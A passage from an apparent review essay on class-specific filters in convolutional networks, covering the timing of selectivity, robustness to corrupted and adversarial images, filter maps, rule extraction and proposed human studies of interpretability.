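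To test whether the early surge mattered, the researchers applied Leavitt and Morcos' penalty to the first three groups with a weight of −20. Applying it from the start made the networks significantly less accurate on both training and new images. When the researchers waited until epoch 5, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. Starting the penalty at any point from epoch 1 onwards had similarly little effect, so the first epoch was critical.

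The accuracy loss was reversible. Networks that had the penalty for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, while those that kept it were still behind after 60 epochs.

The researchers suggest an explanation, which they present as speculation. At the start of training, a network behaves almost like a single linear layer, and its early and late layers represent images in similar ways. Class-selective units in early layers could then offer a crude shortcut that later layers pass on until the network learns something better, and the selective units that remain in early layers would be left over from this stage. The researchers' measurements support the similarity between layers but do not show that the network uses this shortcut.

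Part of the damage may also come from the size of the penalty. With a weight of −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of 6.9, so in the first epoch the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss. With a weight of −1, starting the penalty at epoch 5 instead of epoch 0 made little difference. Applying an equally strong penalty to some property unrelated to classes would help show whether the loss of selectivity was responsible.

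Rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs, or during just one early epoch, lowered accuracy even at a weight of 1, so the early surge does not mean that more selectivity would be better. This may matter for when to begin class-specific training. PICNN normally starts from a pretrained network, which has already passed through this phase, and Liang and colleagues gave their network for animal photographs ten epochs of ordinary training before introducing the gates. On CIFAR-10, though, they trained from random weights with the gates from the start and lost no accuracy.

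The last group of layers was also the exception in the removal test on fully trained networks mentioned earlier, where removing the most selective channels first did more damage than removing channels in random order. Late layers thus tend to be selective after ordinary training, and the network depends on that selectivity, so they are a sensible place to train class-specific filters.

### Damaged and adversarial images

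Accuracy can be measured on altered images as well as clean ones. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested how class selectivity affects a network's response to both natural corruption, such as noise or blur, and adversarial changes made by an attacker.

Less selective networks were more accurate on images with natural corruption. On corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity (α = −2) raised ResNet18's accuracy from 13.5 per cent to 17 per cent, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19 types on CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity made no difference at small weights and lowered accuracy at larger ones. The results were similar after the researchers controlled for accuracy on clean images, so the gains weren't just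 due to the less selective networks being better classifiers overall.

Adversarial changes had the opposite effect, with more selective networks resisting them better than less selective ones. One attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Another, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this in many small steps. Leavitt and Morcos found that in more selective networks, sensitivity to changes in the image varied more from unit to unit and from image to image. They believe the more consistent sensitivity of units in less selective networks gives an attacker more to exploit.

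Whether selectivity makes a network safer therefore depends on the threat. Bad weather can corrupt a camera's images without any attacker, while adversarial changes matter where someone has a reason to deceive the classifier. These results come from changing selectivity in all convolutional layers. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report tests on naturally corrupted images, so it is unclear whether class-specific filters in the last layer alone would have the same drawback.

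Liang and colleagues' detector of adversarial images relies on a mismatch between layers. In a network's early layers, an adversarial image usually resembles its original class, while in the late layers it resembles the class that the network mistakes it for. Class-specific filters should make the mistaken class easier to identify and the mismatch easier to detect. The detector is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on the average responses of every convolutional layer in ResNet20. The researchers tested it on images from the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks. The table gives the detector's error for different numbers of training images per class, averaged over five repetitions.

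| Attack | Network | 500 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Standard | 4.76% | 4.60% | 4.15% |
| FGSM | Gated | 4.50% | 3.94% | 3.84% |
| PGD | Standard | 5.03% | 6.20% | 4.08% |
| PGD | Gated | 4.52% | 3.95% | 3.25% |
| CW | Standard | 7.33% | 6.76% | 6.46% |
| CW | Gated | 7.03% | 6.18% | 5.87% |

The gated network did better in all nine comparisons, but the differences are small. For PGD on the standard network, the detector's error rose from 5.03 to 6.20 per cent when the training data doubled, and then fell to 4.08 per cent. More data should not make a detector worse, so errors probably vary by a point or more for reasons unrelated to the gates. The gap of 0.83 points with 2,000 images is within that range. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, which an attacker who knew about it would try to do.

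Liang and colleagues also report how well the networks classify adversarial images, as opposed to detecting them, but only for attacks that use the network's predicted probabilities and not its weights. The single-pixel attack mentioned earlier succeeded much less often against the gated network than against the standard one. So did a local search attack, which succeeded 2 per cent of the time against the gated network and 15 per cent against the standard one. These gaps are much larger than those for detection, and they are in the same direction as Leavitt and Morcos' results. But in this test the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images was 88.03 per cent and the gated network's was 88.85 per cent, about three points lower than Liang and colleagues report elsewhere for what they describe as the same networks. They do not explain the difference, but they could have used only some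 of the test images, in which case the success rates may rest on a small sample.

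## Whether class-specific filters help people understand a decision

Some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if class-specific training helped people understand why a network classified an image as it did. One objection is that the name of a class-specific filter adds little to the prediction itself. For example, if the network predicts "ship", the explanation is that the ship filters responded.

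### A filter named "ship"

Suppose a layer has one filter per class, and the classifier gives each filter a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other. The score for "ship" is then the ship filter's average response, so a list of the filters' responses is the same as a list of the class scores. Adding more filters per class makes the list longer but only repeats the same class names. The ResNet-152 that Liang and colleagues trained on six kinds of animal has 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer, an average of at least 341 per class. An explanation of why it predicted "cat" could therefore list several hundred filters with the same label, "cat".

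People also can't tell from the name what in the picture activated the filter. Imagine two networks with ten equally common classes, one with a filter that responds to hulls and the other with a filter that responds to water. Each filter switches on for 95 per cent of the ship photographs and 2 per cent of the others. The hull filter misses a few oddly shaped ships, and the water filter misses the ships in dry dock.

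| Photograph | Hull filter | Water filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | On | On |
| Ship in dry dock | On | Off |
| Empty sea | Off | On |
| Truck on a road | Off | Off |

Both filters have a selectivity index of 0.96 and a mutual information score of 0.245, and any other measure that depends only on class labels and responses will also be the same for both. For a ship at sea, both networks produce the same explanation, that the ship filter responded. The networks differ on the dry dock and the empty sea, where a person would most want to know the reason for the prediction.

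The name still helps narrow a search, since someone investigating a "ship" prediction can start with the ship filters. By examining those filters, they may then learn more than the names tell them, either that two classes share a filter or, from its map, which part of the image it responded to.

### Shared filters and mistaken classes

A filter that belongs to both "car" and "truck" detects something the two classes have in common, so it cannot just duplicate the network's output. It may help explain why the network confuses the two classes.

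Liang and colleagues think shared filters probably cause such confusions, because the filter responses to misclassified images in their CIFAR-10 network often resembled the gates of a similar class, as measured by cosine similarity. In a toy example with three filters, the gates for cars are (1, 0, 1) and the gates for trucks are (0, 1, 1). Both classes share filter 3, which might respond to wheels.

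| Truck photograph | Responses of filters 1, 2 and 3 | Cosine with the car row | Cosine with the truck row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Misclassified as a car | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The toy example suggests a slightly different explanation. If the classifier's weights equal the gates, the misclassified truck scores 1.5 for "car" and 1.3 for "truck". The wheel filter adds 0.9 to both scores, so the difference between them comes only from the other two filters. The network makes the mistake because filter 1, which belongs only to cars, responds to a truck.

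The finding is also less informative than it looks, because the classifier calculates its scores from these same responses. A truck that it calls a car must therefore have produced responses that favour "car". A count of how often the network mistakes each class for another would also reveal the confusion between cars and trucks, without reference to filters. Shared filters could add a reason for the confusion if someone examined filter 3 and found that it responds to wheels.

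### Whether a filter's map covers the object

A ship filter's map can help show whether the filter responds to hulls or to water. If the map lies mostly on the sea, its overlap with the ship's outline will be close to zero.

Liang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the six animal classes from PASCAL VOC. They made three kinds of map. A gradient map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect one filter's average response. An activation map is one filter's channel, enlarged to the size of the picture. A class activation map combines all the filters. They cut each map off at a threshold and used intersection over union (IoU) to compare the marked area with the animal's outline. Unlike in Network Dissection, they calculated the IoU for each picture and then averaged, so a filter that completely missed an animal lowered the average.

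The gated network did better for almost all classes. These are the results for cats:

| Map | Average IoU, gated | Average IoU, standard | IoU required to count as a success | Successes, gated | Successes, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, one filter | 0.288 | 0.257 | 0.2 | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| Activation map, one filter | 0.467 | 0.382 | 0.3 | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Class activation map, all filters | 0.403 | 0.368 | 0.3 | 83.8% | 78.3% |

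Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to class-specific filters responding more strongly to the relevant object and less to the background. The largest gain, for single activation maps, may come partly from how they set the threshold. For each filter, they marked the top 30 per cent of its responses over the whole test set. A filter that responds equally to all six animals will therefore mark about 30 per cent of every picture, while one that responds mainly to cats can mark much more than 30 per cent of each cat picture, because most of its marked area will be in those pictures.

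A filter that marks a larger area can score higher even when it is less accurate. Suppose a cat fills 60 per cent of a picture. A filter that marks 30 per cent of the picture, all on the cat, has an IoU of 30/60, or 0.5. A filter that marks 60 per cent of the picture, with 45 per cent on the cat and 15 per cent on the background, has an IoU of 45/75, or 0.6. Marking the whole picture would also score 0.6, which is higher than any average in the table. The animals probably filled much of each picture, because the researchers had cropped the photographs to individual animals.

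The class activation maps avoid this problem because the method marks the top 30 per cent of values within each picture. The gated network's advantage for cats was only 0.035 with these maps, compared with 0.085 with single activation maps. Even this smaller difference may not be due to the gates alone. Training changed only the last block of layers in the gated network but the last two blocks in the standard one, and gated epochs started with a learning rate 100 times higher than standard epochs.

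Better overlap is evidence that the filters respond to the animal and not to the sofa or the grass, which rules out some misleading explanations. But the score for a cat filter uses only pictures of cats, so a filter that outlined every animal equally well would score the same as one that outlined only cats. Better overlap therefore isn't evidence that a filter responds to only one kind of animal. It also doesn't identify the feature that matters, since a map that covers a whole ship doesn't show whether the network relied on the hull, the mast or the lettering on the side.

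Guo and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make three heat maps for each animal photograph: one from all the filters, one from the cluster for the animal's class, and one from the remaining filters. They compared the maps by eye and reported no overlap scores. In PICNN, the class cluster's map sometimes highlighted more of the animal than the map from all the filters, for example more of a cat's body or a horse's head. The remaining filters mostly highlighted background such as meadow and road. In the standard network, the three maps looked much the same, which they take as proof that its filters are entangled.

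That conclusion doesn't follow, because the standard network's clusters were random, as in the removal tests. Even if it had filters that responded only to cats, some would fall inside the cat cluster and some outside it, so the maps from both groups would highlight the cat. The maps from PICNN are more informative. If its cat cluster had learned sofas instead of cats, the map should have highlighted the sofa. But we can't tell from a few selected pictures how often the maps are this clear.

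### Turning filters into rules

A filter's response is a number, and people may find it easier to follow a short rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the example of a rule that classifies an image as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow and does not detect a sink. The framework that produces such rules is called NeSyFOLD. It works in four steps:

1. Run the training images through a CNN and measure the overall strength of each filter's map.
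2. Use a threshold to turn each strength into "on" or "off", so that every image becomes a row of ones and zeros.
3. Pass the rows and their class labels to a program that learns rules. The program looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few others, and then learns exceptions.
4. Name each filter after the labelled object or objects that its map matches, much as Network Dissection does.

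For a new image, the CNN computes the on-off values, and the rules use them to choose the class in place of the network's fully connected layers. A second program can then print the chain of conditions that led to that choice.

Switching filters to on or off discards information. If the threshold is 8.8, strengths of 0 and 8.7 both become "off", although the original classifier would treat them very differently. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) blame this step for most of the accuracy lost in rule extraction. To reduce this loss, they train the filters to be nearly on or off before the rules are written.

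#### A loss that makes filters binary

The method chooses K filters for each class. For an image of that class, these filters have a target of 1 and all the others have a target of 0. It then converts the strength s of each filter's map into a value between 0 and 1:

v = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t))

The threshold t is 0.6 times the filter's average strength plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. For example, a filter with an average strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 8.8. Its value is 0.96 at a strength of 12 and 0.14 at a strength of 7.

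The sparsity loss is the cross-entropy between these values and their targets, averaged over all filters and images. If the filter above belongs to "bedroom" and responds to a bedroom with a strength of 12, its loss is only 0.04. If it responds equally strongly to a kitchen, where its target is 0, the loss is 3.24. The full loss is

L = CE + 5 × (sparsity loss)

where CE is the network's usual classification error. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1 and learns the rules from the results.

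Padalkar and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. Six of their seven datasets contain scenes from Places, and the seventh contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They compared their method with NeSyFOLD combined with Elite BackProp, the earlier way of tying each class to a few filters. The table shows averages over five runs, using the best version of the new loss. "Conditions" is the total number of filter conditions in the rules.

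| Dataset | Classes | CNN accuracy, new loss | Rule accuracy, Elite BackProp | Conditions, Elite BackProp | Rule accuracy, new loss | Conditions, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom and bedroom | 2 | 97% | 92% | 12 | 98% | 5 |
| The same plus kitchen | 3 | 94% | 86% | 16 | 95% | 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 96% | 91% | 7 | 97% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 88% | 78% | 23 | 89% | 18 |
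| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85% | 67% | 30 | 75% | 8 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 69% | 44% | 65 | 61% | 29 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 85% | 99 | 95% | 43 |
| Average | | 90% | 78% | 36 | 87% | 17 |

On average, the new rules were 9 points more accurate than the old ones and had about half as many conditions. They were only 3 points less accurate than the CNN on average, but the gap varied widely between datasets. With two or three classes, the rules were slightly more accurate than the CNN. They were 10 points less accurate with five kinds of room and 8 points less accurate with ten. The seven datasets also overlap, since bathrooms and bedrooms appear in four of them.

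The best version chose each class's filters at random before training. Choosing the filters that already responded most strongly to a class gave an average accuracy of 86 per cent and 24 conditions. A fixed random assignment worked well here, at least for extracting rules, although Guo and colleagues objected to assigning filters in advance. Padalkar and colleagues did not compare it with a learned gate matrix.

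#### What short rules explain

Padalkar and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of conditions in the rules, citing a 2019 study of human participants by Lage and colleagues. A rule with two conditions is easier to read than one with twenty, but a very short set of rules can raise the objection about ship filters again. The traffic-sign rules have 43 conditions for 43 classes, an average of one each. A typical rule may therefore amount to "this is a stop sign if filter 203 is on", where filter 203 was trained to switch on for stop signs.

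Another experiment by Padalkar and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the ordinary classification error and trained the network on the sparsity loss alone. The rules still reached 79 per cent accuracy on average, with only 14 conditions. The targets in the sparsity loss come from the class labels, so the loss trains the filters to indicate the class. The filters become something like a second output layer, and the rules classify images from their outputs. This makes the result less remarkable than Padalkar and colleagues suggest.

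Naming each filter after the objects it responds to, rather than after its class, could make such rules informative. In the network for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the leading bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter to beds, and the kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. Similarly, comparing a ship filter's responses with labelled pixels could show whether it responds to ships or to water.

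The names need separate testing, however, because swapping "bed" and "sink" would leave every prediction unchanged but make any explanation that used those names wrong. The illustrations show only the three images that activated each leading filter most strongly. Gale and colleagues found, with their Monarch neuron and bus units, that neither the images that most strongly activate a unit nor a high overlap with labelled objects is a reliable guide to its behaviour. Some filters also have no simple name. One is labelled "wall3_cabinet2", where the numbers only distinguish it from other filters with similar names.

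The rules may not explain the original CNN's decisions. Padalkar and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of test images for which the rules and the CNN give the same answer. It averaged 87 per cent for the best version but was only 63 per cent on images of ten kinds of room. For the other 37 per cent of those images, the rules describe a decision the CNN did not make. This problem disappears if the rules replace the CNN's classifier, because the rules then make the decision, but they are less accurate.

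*Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends rule extraction from CNNs to vision transformers, which have no convolutional filters to serve as conditions in the rules.

### What people can tell from a unit

All these methods rely on measurements that need no human judgement, such as overlap or the number of conditions. A more direct test is to show people a unit and find out what they learn.

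Gale and colleagues showed viewers computer-generated images designed to activate individual units of AlexNet as strongly as possible. They asked whether the images for each unit showed a common object, and required 80 per cent agreement. Only 4.3 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer met this standard, compared with 59.3 per cent of output units.

The low figure for the convolutional layer fits Liang and colleagues' view that ordinary filters are hard to read. The figure for output units matters more for class-specific filters, because each output unit stands for exactly one class. Viewers still could not agree on an object for about 40 per cent of output units, so tying a unit to a class doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what activates it. If class-specific training raised the figure for late filters, that might only mean they had become more like output units.

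The generated images may also be part of the problem. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a unit's behaviour instead of naming an object. Participants saw example images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with generated examples and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs (guessing would give 50 per cent). So people can learn something about a unit that they might struggle to name.

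That task is easier than explaining a decision, because the two photographs can differ in many ways. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They asked people which of two patches of the same photograph would change the unit's response more if it were covered. Seeing examples helped only a little. People were right 60 per cent of the time without any, 68 per cent with generated ones, and 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds, including ordinary photographs.

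Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. None had units that people found easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014. Larger models and larger training sets made no difference. Researchers may have to train models directly for units that are easier to understand, which is a reason to try methods such as class-specific training.

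### Testing people on class-specific filters

No published experiment seems to have tested whether class-specific training helps people understand a network better. Liang et al., Guo et al., and Padalkar et al. evaluate their methods without human participants.

The tasks above would need some changes first. Suppose participants see nine photographs that activate a ship filter, then choose between a new photograph of a ship and one of a dog. Almost everyone will choose the ship, whether the filter responds to hulls or to water. Participants would score very well on class-specific filters even if they had learned only the class name. It would be better to have them choose between a ship in dry dock and a ship at sea, or between a photograph with the hull covered and one with the water covered.

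A full experiment could use a matched pair of networks, one trained normally and one trained to have class-specific filters. The two should be about equally accurate, since people may find a more accurate network easier to predict. Participants would see a photograph and try to predict the network's answer. One group would get no explanation, while other groups would see the responses and example images of the filters that contributed most to the scores, from either the ordinary or the class-specific network. The explanation must not include the predicted class, so at least one group shown class-specific filters must not see the filters' class names. Otherwise participants could read the answer from them.

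The choice of photographs matters as much as the choice of groups. Liang and colleagues' gated network classifies about 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a participant could predict its answer about that often by ignoring the explanation and naming the object. If the network were wrong on half the test photographs, this strategy would work only half the time. Some photographs should also show an object without its usual surroundings, such as a ship in dry dock, or the surroundings without the object, such as an empty sea.

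Another group could receive the class-specific filters with their names shuffled. If these participants made worse predictions but were just as confident, they would be finding the names convincing even though the names misinformed them. This comparison would test Leavitt and Morcos' concern that researchers trust selective units partly because such units are easy to think about.

After the prediction task, researchers could ask participants which of two patches the network needed, or which class it would stop recognising if certain filters were silenced. They could check both answers by running the network on the altered image or with those filters silenced. The silencing question might favour class-specific filters even if the patch question did not, because the filters' names directly indicate which class depends on them, but not whether they respond to hulls or water.
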